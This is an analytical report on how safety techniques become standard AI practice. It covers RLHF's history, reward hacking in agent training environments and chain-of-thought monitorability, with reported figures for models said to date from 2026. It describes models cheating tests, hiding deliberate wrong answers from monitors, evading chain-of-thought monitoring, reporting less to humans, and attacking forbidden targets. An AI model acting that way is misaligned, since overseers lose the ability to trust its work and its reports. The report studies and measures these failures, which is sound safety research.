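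The tax can change a lot over time. Leike roughly guessed that using RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT cost OpenAI, in total, 5 to 20 per cent as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that cost doesn't depend on the size of the model, so it would be a smaller share of a larger project. The work took about nine months the first time and about three months later on, because the team could reuse code and data. But the tax can also rise. *Safety tax functions* treats it as varying with the technology's capability, and Leike expected current techniques to eventually stop working on more capable models.

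### Four routes into standard practice

Developers adopt a safety technique most readily when it also improves the product. If the benefit customers notice outweighs the technique's drawbacks, its overall alignment tax is negative. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, warned that a technique with a high tax "might not see adoption". Once developers have another good enough fix for the same complaint, the safety technique no longer improves anything customers care about, so developers lose this reason to adopt it.

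Developers who use shared code and data can adopt a technique without deciding to. Whoever writes the library bears most of the development tax, once. Other developers then have reason to keep the technique as long as the rest of the tax is less than the trouble of removing it, which may take only an afternoon. This route closes as large developers build their own training software and environments. It partly reopens when many of them copy a new release, as they did with DeepSeek's R1.

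A standard test can lead developers to accept a higher safety tax. The test is inexpensive to run, and a developer takes on the tax only if it wants a better score. The tax therefore has to be smaller than the loss in sales or reputation from a bad score. A test can also be introduced fairly late, since developers publish new results with every model. This is harder once buyers rely on a few familiar tests, and a test loses its value when nearly every model passes it.

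Researchers on the team building a method can propose a technique before anyone has measured its alignment tax and then work on reducing the tax themselves, so their managers have to accept a high tax only for a while. But the chance to influence a method this way ends earliest. For example, OpenAI must have chosen o1's rewards before outsiders knew there was a new method to influence.

### From backflips to chatbots

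Paul Christiano began writing about training AI systems on human evaluations in 2015. Christiano (2023) recalls in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought human evaluations were too expensive to be practical. He wanted to show that the basic method worked so that people would start on its deeper problems, such as how to judge actions whose consequences are hard to evaluate.

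*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a paper from OpenAI and DeepMind, tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A reward model trained on these choices scores the rest, so people have to judge less than 1 per cent of what the agent does.

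The reward model scores each moment of a clip and adds up the scores. If the totals for two clips are r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is

P = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

If the first clip's total is 2 and the second's is 1, for example, the predicted chance that the person picks the first is about 73 per cent. If the person picks the second, training lowers the first total and raises the second. After hundreds of comparisons, the scores roughly reflect what people want, although nobody has written it down as a formula.

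On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agents matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games but failed to get past the first level of Qbert. The team also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. Human feedback was affordable. About 5,000 comparisons took five hours of human work, worth $36 at the American minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari game cost about $25.

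When the reward model learned only from comparisons people made at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same volley indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues concluded from this failure that people have to keep giving feedback as the agent changes.

Bringing the method to language models took several more years. According to Christiano, a prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving started a larger team at OpenAI. The team built much of the necessary software and finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano later took over the team and refined the result until it seemed ready for products, and Ryan Lowe then led the work to add it to them. An outside researcher with the same idea would have needed access to OpenAI's models and several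 years of support.

To train InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. They preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When InstructGPT was the same size as GPT-3, they preferred its answers about 85 per cent of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. The largest model's final training used less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

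At first, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues removed most of this loss by mixing some ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning, though the model still lagged on a few tests. The remaining losses were small compared with the improvement that customers could see.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI also trained with RLHF, came out in November 2022. It had 100 million monthly users by January, according to a UBS estimate quoted in comments on Christiano's post. Other developers then had a published recipe and a very strong commercial reason to use it. Many former OpenAI employees also worked at Anthropic, another early user of RLHF, and brought some of the knowledge with them. Developers have kept using RLHF since then, even in reasoning models, where DeepSeek moved it towards the end of training.

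### The dispute over RLHF

Critics of the work say it helped start a commercial race. One commenter on Christiano's post argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's effect was comparable to $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. The commenter also doubted that others would soon have built RLHF systems, because no other capabilities-focused company except Anthropic had done so in the year and a half before ChatGPT.

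Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because people hadn't realised how good language models had become. He thought training on well-written dialogues would have had a similar effect. He also expected that John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have found RLHF or something equally good without his work. He guessed that his own research from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days, and that the release of ChatGPT had brought it closer by one to four weeks.

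Comparing two versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI released in 2022 might settle this. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on examples and highly rated outputs, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano said side-by-side tests showed a real but modest improvement. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI might also have changed the pretraining data, so the difference may not be due to RLHF alone. The critic later cited Sydney, the aggressive early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF was not commercially viable. But this argument relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney.

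How much the safety researchers helped or harmed by developing RLHF depends largely on when others would have developed it. If others would have done so soon, the researchers did little to speed up AI, but they also deserve little credit for making chatbots better behaved. If it would otherwise have taken years, both effects were large. A commenter raised this problem, and Christiano answered that it still matters to do things sooner and in a different way. That is reasonable, but it makes RLHF look less like a case of steering and more like the Canadian neural network programme, which brought forward a method that was probably coming anyway.

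Another criticism is that RLHF corrects only the faults people can see. Raters can mark down an insult, but not a plausible lie they believe. Developers might then feel safe too early and neglect more fundamental problems. Christiano accepted that some bad outputs look fine, but he thought that without RLHF, developers would have covered up the obvious faults with cruder fixes. He also thought that RLHF gives researchers realistic examples of models misleading their overseers. Researchers can still train models without RLHF for comparison.

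The InstructGPT results partly support the critics. When asked to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size, because it was better at following instructions. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73 per cent of the time, so they sometimes disagreed even about visible faults. RLHF made the models more useful and better behaved in ordinary conversation. Nobody in this debate has shown that it made them safer in situations where people can't judge the result, which is the problem Christiano hoped RLHF would be a step towards solving.

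RLHF shows that researchers inside a company can get a safety technique adopted when customers like the result. It is poor evidence that they could do the same for a technique that makes the product slower or less capable.

### Shortcuts in agent training

Developers of agents already have a commercial reason to prevent some kinds of reward hacking. For the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use RL environments. They consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of a good environment. A model asked to fix a bug might, for example, reward hack by finding a later version of the program in which somebody has already fixed it.

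A task typically costs $200 to $2,000 to buy, and Barber and Denain cite an estimate that developers spend about $2,400 on computing power for each task during training. If a $500 task teaches the model to cheat, the wasted computing power costs almost five times as much as the task. Drawing on experience with reinforcement learning on Google's Gemini, Auriel W writes in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* that faulty environments make models worse and that researchers discard these environments. In one example, a customer support agent earns its reward when a ticket's status changes to "resolved", so it learns to change the status without solving the customer's problem.

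Basic checks on environments therefore probably have a negative tax, like RLHF. They also matter for safety. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) cites research in which models that learned to cheat in coding environments went on to behave badly in other ways.

Rajan measured how often the tests in such environments accept a wrong answer. He took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, and had a language model write code that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. He then ran this code and the correct fix on various inputs. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the code, the tests accepted code that behaved differently from the correct fix in 22 per cent of tasks. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was 58 per cent. Not every difference is a fault, and the code differed on a case in the bug report in fewer tasks, 8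 per cent for the older model and 22 per cent for the newer one. But the newer model cheated the same tests much more often, so an environment that was safe enough for one generation of models may not be for the next.

He also checked 873 successful attempts from the data behind an open coding agent, all with code that differed from the reference fix. A language model judged about 7 per cent of them to be wrong, although they had passed the tests. One patch made an exception for the exact position in a data structure that the test checked, and another removed security checks from a login system. These figures deserve some caution because Rajan worked alone, the 49 tasks were nearly the first 50 in the collection, and only language models judged which of the agent's fixes were wrong. The calls to language models for the audit cost $87 in total, so an outsider with a small grant could repeat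 it on many other environments.

Repairs are harder than audits. Rajan asked a language model to write extra tests that would catch the cheating, but 62 per cent of them rejected the correct fix. Running each new test on the correct fix first filters out these bad tests, and running it on the wrong fix shows whether it catches the error. With both checks, he obtained working tests for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes in the open agent's data.

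### Which checks have developers adopted?

Some developers now describe protections against reward hacking as part of their normal training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) explains that before training, Xiaomi's team has an AI agent look for ways to cheat in each environment, and the team then fixes the faults the agent finds. During training, the team audits the model's attempts, and a grader sets the reward to zero when it confirms that the model cheated. Xiaomi reports that the share of confirmed cheating stayed below 2 per cent, which excludes any cheating the grader missed.

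*IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a similar system. Its developers block access to existing solutions, check commands while the agent is working, and exclude attempts with confirmed cheating from training. An agent that tries a forbidden command gets an explanation and can continue without the command. Companies that keep their methods secret may do as much or more.

Shared infrastructure could spread such checks to developers who wouldn't build their own. OpenEnv's *RFC008 Environment auto validation* proposes automatic checks for every environment submitted to its public collection. An environment would have to run at scale, be secure, help a model improve and not be prone to reward hacking. Setting a default this way would take little work, since one check could cover thousands of environments, but it would matter only if developers use the collection.

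Standard tests for reward hacking are at an earlier stage. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) proposes planting known shortcuts in an environment, such as a hidden file that contains the solution. If the agent opens the file, the software records it, so nobody has to interpret the agent's behaviour. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the idea to Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through the command line. The method reliably detects use of the planted shortcuts but can't measure how often agents find others. An agent might also learn to avoid obvious planted shortcuts and continue to cheat in other ways.

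A reporting standard would need to specify what developers count. Xiaomi reports how often its model cheated, while Rajan reports how many tasks a model could cheat on. A developer could score well on one measure and badly on the other. Rajan recommends that anyone who publishes a figure like his name the attacking model and repeat the attack several times. Otherwise, a developer could make its environments look secure by testing them with a weak attacker.

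There is still little evidence that these measures make models safer. Rajan cites a controlled experiment in which training on leaky tests changed results on new programming problems by only 0.2 percentage points. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found it harder than expected to make models learn to cheat through reinforcement learning in a test environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. When the researchers instead trained models on examples of cheating, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models much more readily developed a general tendency to cheat than Alibaba's Qwen 3 models did. The harm from a leaky environment may therefore depend heavily on which model trains in it.

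Fixing environments early may also be less urgent than the previous section's estimate of about 12 years of work for 3,000 environments suggested. According to Rajan, the maintainers of the benchmark SWE-bench Pro reviewed 731 tasks in 404 hours of engineering work, and repaired or removed 480 of them. At that rate, 3,000 tasks would take one engineer less than a year. However, Rajan could still cheat on 23 of 100 tasks he sampled from the repaired version. Late repairs take a manageable amount of work, but they don't reliably fix every task, and they can't undo what models have already learned from the faulty ones.

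### When the method changes

Work on one training method may lose much of its value when developers move to another. A funder who paid for better human rankings in 2023 would have improved a stage of training that became less important once reasoning models arrived. It is also hard to know which method to prepare for. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be broadly similar to the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. One of them, Daniel Filan, pointed out that many people had earlier expected it to resemble AlphaGo, the Go-playing program.

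Two of the seven thought researchers should concentrate on current models no matter how likely a change was, because nobody can study a system that doesn't exist yet. That is a good reason to start with the current method, but it doesn't ensure that the results will still apply after a change.

Some tools carry over to new methods. Researchers used reward models with simulated robots in the 2017 experiments, then with language models, and later with reasoning models. Christiano also argued that more ambitious proposals need the same components. One such proposal is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge.

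*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence that safety techniques transfer between models. In one experiment, researchers planted a hidden trigger that made a small Qwen model misbehave, then found a change to the model's internal states that stopped the misbehaviour. They adapted the change to a larger Qwen model and to a Llama model with a different design. In both models, the trigger worked almost every time before the change and less than 5 per cent of the time after it. The experiment shows transfer between models of different sizes and designs, but not from one training method to the next.

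How well a safety tool carries over to a new method probably depends on whether it is tied to the way agents are trained or to the behavior of particular models. Any method that trains agents on automatically scored tasks will need tests the agent can't alter and answers it can't look up. A list of the tricks that one generation of models used will go out of date much sooner.

The next change may already be starting. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to work as an organisation, with one copy as chief executive and up to eight others as specialists. All the copies shared one reward. The team still had to check its environments for leaked answers and other ways to cheat, so this kind of checking remained useful.

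But training groups of agents also produced a problem that these checks don't address. The agents almost always refused to take harmful actions, yet in two of three test scenarios they became less likely to report problems to humans as training went on. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because the training didn't reward reporting, though they haven't tested that explanation. Better-protected tests would not have helped, since the agents could do every task honestly and still not report what the others were doing.

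## Did the effort to keep models' reasoning readable succeed?

In July 2025, researchers from rival AI companies jointly asked developers to protect the readability of reasoning models' chains of thought, which had arisen more or less by accident. The researchers offered no money and had no legal power to enforce the request, so what followed is the clearest recent test of whether norms alone can steer AI research. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's new flagship model still reasoned in text that people could mostly follow, but OpenAI reported that this text revealed substantially less about the model's behaviour than earlier models' reasoning had.

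### Why reasoning models write readable text

A transformer sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through a fixed stack of layers. Results pass only from earlier layers to later ones. To feed a late result into an early layer, the model has to write a token, which enters the first layer with the rest of the text. Suppose a problem takes 60 steps, each depending on the one before, and the model can do 10 in one pass through the layers. It needs at least six passes, so it has to write something useful at least five times before it can answer.

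*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), the position paper that made the request, calls this the necessity to think out loud. It adds that models also have a propensity to do so, and often write out their reasoning when they don't need to. The text could in principle be a private code, but pretraining on human writing leaves models with a strong tendency to use words in their ordinary senses.

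Training for reasoning mostly rewards the final answer, so a model isn't rewarded for making its reasoning look respectable. The reasoning may therefore contain things that the answer would not, such as a plan to cheat. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their reward. A monitor, usually a second language model, can search for such remarks. Monitorability is how well an overseer can predict a model's behavior from its chain of thought, which need not be a complete record of the computation.

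People made these choices for reasons other than safety. As with the Navy's reactors, the choices turned out to matter later, though this time the effect happened to be good.

### What the researchers asked for

The position paper's 41 authors include Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen of OpenAI, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, as well as people from Meta, Amazon and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever were among four experts who endorsed it. Some could influence training decisions directly, but they signed as individuals and did not commit their employers. Nobody on the list worked for a Chinese developer. That gap mattered because DeepSeek had trained the chain of thought of its R1 model to be harmless, and R1 had shaped the reasoning of many other models.

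Korbak and colleagues wanted developers to build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety documents that accompany a new model), and use those results when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a company might go back to an earlier version of the model. They also wanted companies considering an architecture without readable reasoning to weigh the loss of that reasoning and, if they released the model, explain the decision in the system card.

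They did not ask for a ban on training the chain of thought, because rewarding good reasoning steps might improve a model's safety enough to justify a small loss of monitorability. They also made no recommendation on showing the reasoning to users, because companies that showed it would be tempted to train it to look safe.

They expected monitorability to erode in several ways:

- **More reinforcement learning.** Earlier training relied on text that people had written or rated. Rewards for correct results don't keep a model close to human language, so its wording may drift as developers do more of this training.
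- **Direct training of the reasoning.** A developer may reward short, polite or well-styled reasoning, which can make the text a worse guide to how the model reached its answer.
- **Indirect pressure.** The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to please people can change the reasoning too. Even repairing environments can do harm. If a developer fixes only the cheating its monitor finds, then over many training runs it may select for cheating that the monitor misses.
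- **New architectures.** In latent reasoning, a model carries intermediate results in its internal states instead of writing them out, and could eventually do without readable text altogether.

They also warned, in a passage on limitations, that models might come to do more complex reasoning without writing anything down, and that more advanced models might hide their reasoning on purpose.

The request required little of developers, because it mostly defended their existing practices, such as OpenAI's policy of not training o1's reasoning to please anyone. In terms of Arthur's model, the researchers were pushing for the option already in the lead, which is when a small push should work best.

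Such commitments are hard to verify, even for the companies that make them. A bug that passes the reward model the whole transcript instead of only the answer would accidentally put training pressure on the reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company is "fairly confident" that no significant direct pressure of this kind affected its newest model.

### How much did monitorability fall?

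OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. To measure monitorability, OpenAI gives a model a task and then asks a second model, the monitor, about what the first one did. In some tests, researchers add a hint to the task and ask whether it changed the answer. In others, they ask whether a program passes its tests by cheating, or which method the model used on a mathematics problem. The score combines the share of cases the monitor catches when the behaviour is present with the share it clears when the behaviour is absent. If the two are multiplied, a monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

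By this measure, Astra's chain of thought was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths. Most of the decline came from Astra writing less than Sol at the same effort setting, and more often writing almost nothing, which left the monitor little to read. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length, but it remained in two sets of tasks. One set consisted of health questions with a patient's opinion added. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them.

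A monitor that saw only the models' actions did better on Astra than on Sol. Part of this gain is not reassuring, because in one test it came from Astra being worse at hiding a leak of confidential figures. When the monitor could see everything, it still did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths.

OpenAI and AISI also measured abilities that could weaken monitoring in the future. CoT-Control, a test suite from March 2026, has more than 13,000 tasks that pair an ordinary question with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as writing it only in lower case. Success on these tasks is a bad sign, because a model that can control its chain of thought could also make it misleading.

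| Test | Who ran it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys an instruction about its reasoning, in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens | OpenAI | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeys an instruction about its reasoning, in AISI's own sample | AISI | 48% | 93% |
| Length of mathematics problem, in human working time, that it solves half the time without writing any reasoning | AISI | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
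| Share of deliberate wrong answers that a monitor of the reasoning detects, when the model has instructions to hide them | OpenAI | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

The figure in the first row was only 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5, the model before Sol, so the rise had begun a generation earlier. The third row may matter most, because it bears on whether a model needs to think out loud. Sol would usually have to write out its reasoning on a competition problem that takes a person 20 minutes, whereas Astra could usually solve it without writing anything. AISI cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. But a separate test, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, supports the finding. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten of the test's 37 sets of tasks.

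The damage has limits. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal long reasoning inside innocent-looking text. When OpenAI gave it secret mathematics problems that required written working, a monitor with full access always noticed. Monitors that could see actions as well as reasoning also caught nearly all of the sabotage in OpenAI's tests, but they did badly on deliberate underperformance, because a deliberate wrong answer looks much like an honest mistake. In most of the evasion tests, OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, but in one, Astra became harder to monitor when told only that a monitor was reading its reasoning.

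AISI could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, but found it more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases. Ordinary customers get only summaries, and in AISI's long simulated cyber tasks up to 80 per cent of those summaries were missing. So even readable reasoning may be available only to the developer and a few testers.

### Was it safe to release the model anyway?

OpenAI justified the release by arguing that Astra is better behaved than Sol, so there is less misconduct to catch. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. But these flags came from a monitor that judged the models' chains of thought. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, some of the drop may be misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

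Tests that count actions are more convincing here. OpenAI gave both models extremely hard security exercises and planted an easier target that was off limits. At its highest effort setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. This is good evidence that Astra respects this sort of boundary, although OpenAI notes that the test covers only two planted targets. Astra also mentioned more often than Sol that it might be in a test, which makes its good behaviour harder to interpret.

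The fall in monitorability also matters for investigating failures. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who led one of the outside investigations for the non-profit Redwood Research, as writing that the inquiry would have been "greatly undermined" without the chains of thought. Readable reasoning therefore benefits the developer as well as the public, which is one reason a company might preserve it without outside pressure.

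### What OpenAI confirmed about Astra's design

Two days before the release, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth. An ordinary transformer sends each token through its layers once. In a model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, some layers process each token several times before the model writes the next one. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small published model that runs each token through its 22 blocks of layers twice. This takes about as much computation as 44 separate blocks but needs the weights of only 22. Such a model can still write a chain of thought, but it does more unseen computation between tokens.

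Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, treats Astra's looping as a fact and reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Raschka considers it highly likely that Astra loops but notes that OpenAI has not officially confirmed it. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, confirmed only that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That would fit either a model that loops a few times or an ordinary one with more layers.

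OpenAI also says in the system card that it is "quite confident" architectural changes don't explain the test results. According to the card, Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, alongside its ability to work without written reasoning. Gizmodo reports that Tomek Korbak, the position paper's first author, who now works at OpenAI, thinks monitorability fell because the models had become more intelligent. Outsiders can't check these claims, since OpenAI has published neither the design nor a comparison with an otherwise identical model that doesn't loop.

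*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post written the day before the release, finds Pachocki's figure fairly reassuring, because 32 layers used twice aren't obviously harder to monitor than 64 layers used once. But it also cites an estimate, from open models and with several confounding factors, that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of problem it can solve without writing out its reasoning. Taken at face value, this means that twice the layers would allow problems about six times as long. Reusing layers probably helps less than adding new ones, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how Astra's depth compares with Sol's. Still, a factor of two isn't obviously negligible. Geoffrey Irving of AISI similarly objected that a limit on depth gives little assurance unless it is very low.

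Greenblatt was concerned that the number of loops might be easy to adjust, and that OpenAI, which has kept it low for now, could raise it when a competitor gets ahead. A 3.5-billion-parameter research model from 2025 could run with 64 loops, so a much higher number is possible in principle. However, Nanbeige's developers found that a third loop brought only a small improvement for the extra computation, and ByteDance's Ouro uses four. If that pattern holds for the largest models, developers will have little reason to add many more loops.

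Several critics worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. Kahn quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the position paper, warning that others might go further even if OpenAI doesn't. The temptation depends on how much computing power they would save. A company might give up a 10 per cent saving to uphold a norm, but would find it much harder to give up 50 per cent. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. Raschka describes a September 2026 comparison, SMELT, in which the estimated saving in training was 6.8 to 18 per cent, with computation per token, model size and memory for past tokens held roughly equal.

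### Can overseers monitor latent reasoning?

Losing the text would matter less if overseers could get the same information from a model's internal states. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov compared the two in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (August 2026). They used versions of one small Llama model (one billion parameters) that reasoned in text, in internal states or not at all. They gave each version school mathematics problems and common-sense questions, with and without a hint such as "I think the answer is 1020". They showed the monitor only the attempt made with the hint, and it had to determine whether the hint had changed the answer.

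In mathematics, a reader could often tell from the written reasoning that a hint had changed the model's answer. The answer contradicted the last step of the working in 79 per cent of these cases, compared with 4 per cent when the hint had not changed it. On common-sense questions, where one can find plausible support for almost any answer, the corresponding figures were 26 per cent and 7 per cent.

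The team also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Each monitor's score is the chance that it ranks a case where the hint mattered above one where it didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a new set of mathematics problems, a monitor trained to read the written reasoning scored 0.89, and probes on the two latent models scored 0.87 and 0.85. On new common-sense questions, the text monitor scored 0.64, while the probes scored 0.74 on one latent model and 0.53 on the other.

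Latent reasoning is therefore not always harder to monitor, at least in this setting, but the setting is narrow. The researchers had trained the models to follow hints, neither latent model used recurrent depth, and a billion parameters is tiny by frontier standards. A probe also needs labelled examples of the behaviour it is meant to detect, whereas a person reading a chain of thought may notice misconduct nobody thought to look for. Using a probe also requires access to the model's internals, so if developers replaced text with probes, independent investigators would depend even more on the companies they were investigating.

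Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the decline serious and named one such method, activation monitoring, as a possible addition to reading the chain of thought.

### Can training restore what was lost?

In October 2026, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues took a different approach in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, training models to write reasoning that is more informative about the output. The model attempts the same question several times, and the procedure calculates how likely each output would be after the reasoning from each attempt, including its own. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the output's probability after its own reasoning and its average probability across the reasoning from all attempts, adjusted for output length.

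Suppose a model makes four attempts and one of them ends in the one-word answer "no". That answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If "no" were equally likely after all four, a reader would learn nothing about the answer from the reasoning, and the reward would be zero.

A model could exploit this reward by inventing a private code that links its reasoning to its answers. To discourage that, the method penalises the model for changing the answers it gives after the same reasoning. It also uses no monitor during training, so the model doesn't learn to evade a particular one.

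The team first deliberately lowered monitorability by training OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly. Its average monitorability on difficult science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a four-point scale. Further training with the new reward recovered 56 per cent of this loss and kept 80 per cent of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, which this training had not included, it recovered only 24 per cent of the loss.

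Another experiment began with a small Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and conceal it. A monitor caught 1.4 per cent of its cheating before the new training and 37.4 per cent afterwards, while false alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 per cent. The share of attempts in which the model cheated also fell, from 86 to 27 per cent. According to the paper, the method improved monitoring of undamaged models too.

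This is promising, since brevity accounted for most of Astra's decline in ordinary use. But nobody has published a test of the method on a model as capable as Astra, and a monitor that misses more than 60 per cent of cheating is still a poor one. Once the team allowed for length, the training also made no meaningful difference to how well GPT-OSS-120B could control its reasoning. That matters because Astra's increased control over its reasoning is one of the main reasons to distrust it.

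A strict rule against training the chain of thought would forbid this method, even though it doesn't use a monitor's verdicts and aims to make the reasoning more revealing. Korbak and colleagues had left room for such exceptions, which now seems wise.

### Did the norm steer anything?

The effort's clearest effect was on disclosure. The position paper recommended that developers put monitorability results in system cards, and OpenAI published dozens of pages of them, many unflattering. If Kahn's account is right, OpenAI also held back a more efficient architecture to keep the reasoning legible, and the norm may have influenced that decision. However, OpenAI valued monitoring before the paper appeared and might have done the same without it.

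The norm has not so far constrained a release. OpenAI reported the decline and deployed the model. This is compatible with the paper, which asked only that developers take monitorability into account. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls preserving monitorability "a core goal" of the company's research. The system card adds that OpenAI will not accept further degradation "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are well aligned, but it does not specify the limit.

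A workable alternative, one of the four conditions for successful steering, existed for one part of the problem but perhaps not for the other. Developers can choose between written and latent reasoning, and the better-controlled estimate suggests that they lose little by avoiding loops. It is much less clear that anyone could build a model as capable as Astra that still needed to write down its reasoning. If Korbak is right about the cause, that part of the decline came with greater capability rather than from a choice of design, so a norm about architecture could not have prevented it. Training like Anwar's might still reduce it.

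The push certainly took little effort. Forty-one people wrote a short paper defending an existing default when no leading developer was known to have abandoned it. A stronger norm would now take more work. Kokotajlo wants an industry standard with careful technical specifications, and Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a possible starting point. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of computation that a model can perform without passing through something people can read, such as a written token. Redwood has also proposed that companies disclose how much latent reasoning their architectures allow. This would reveal design details they usually keep secret, so coordination has probably become harder since 2025, although we can't observe how much effort a later push would have taken without the earlier one.

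The effort's weakest point is durability. Models still reason in text, but that reasoning became substantially less useful for oversight within 14 months, even though no developer openly renounced the practice.

The researchers knew which direction was better, and events have mostly supported their view. They were less able to predict which threat would come first. They asked developers to think carefully about new architectures and about training the reasoning, but OpenAI attributes the decline in monitorability to neither. Their paper described the growth of unwritten reasoning as a limitation, and they offered no remedy beyond measuring it. A norm that set a minimum for measured monitorability, whatever the cause of a decline, would have covered this case too.

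## What can modest funding and regulation change during a transition?

Unlike the researchers who asked developers to keep reasoning readable, foundations have money, and governments have money and legal power. But their budgets are much smaller than those of the companies they hope to influence, and a new training method can become standard in less time than it takes to pass a law.

### How small is the money?

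Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital expenditure of about $725 billion for 2026, or about $83 million an hour, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after their first-quarter results.

In June 2025, Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that aims to build a safer kind of AI, with nearly $30 million. Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million in September 2026. The Alignment Project, a research fund run by the British government's AISI, awarded just over £27 million in its first round. Private investors can put far more money into an unproven approach. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that LeCun's company AMI, which aims to build AI that handles the physical world better than ChatGPT does, raised $1.03 billion before it was three months old.

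| Fund | Amount | Time the four companies would take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero at its launch | $30 million | 22 minutes |
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million (about $36 million) | 26 minutes |
| Canada and Germany's commitment to LawZero | Up to C$300 million (about US$216 million) | 2.6 hours |
| AMI's first funding round | $1.03 billion | 12.4 hours |

The comparison is a little unfair, because much of the capital expenditure pays for data centres that serve ordinary cloud customers. But developing a leading system from scratch still costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so the Canadian and German money might cover only one. By contrast, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 cost $294,000, excluding the base model, and LawZero's launch money would have paid for about 100 runs of that size. An outside funder can therefore afford to test new ways of training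 a model, but not to compete with each new generation of frontier models.

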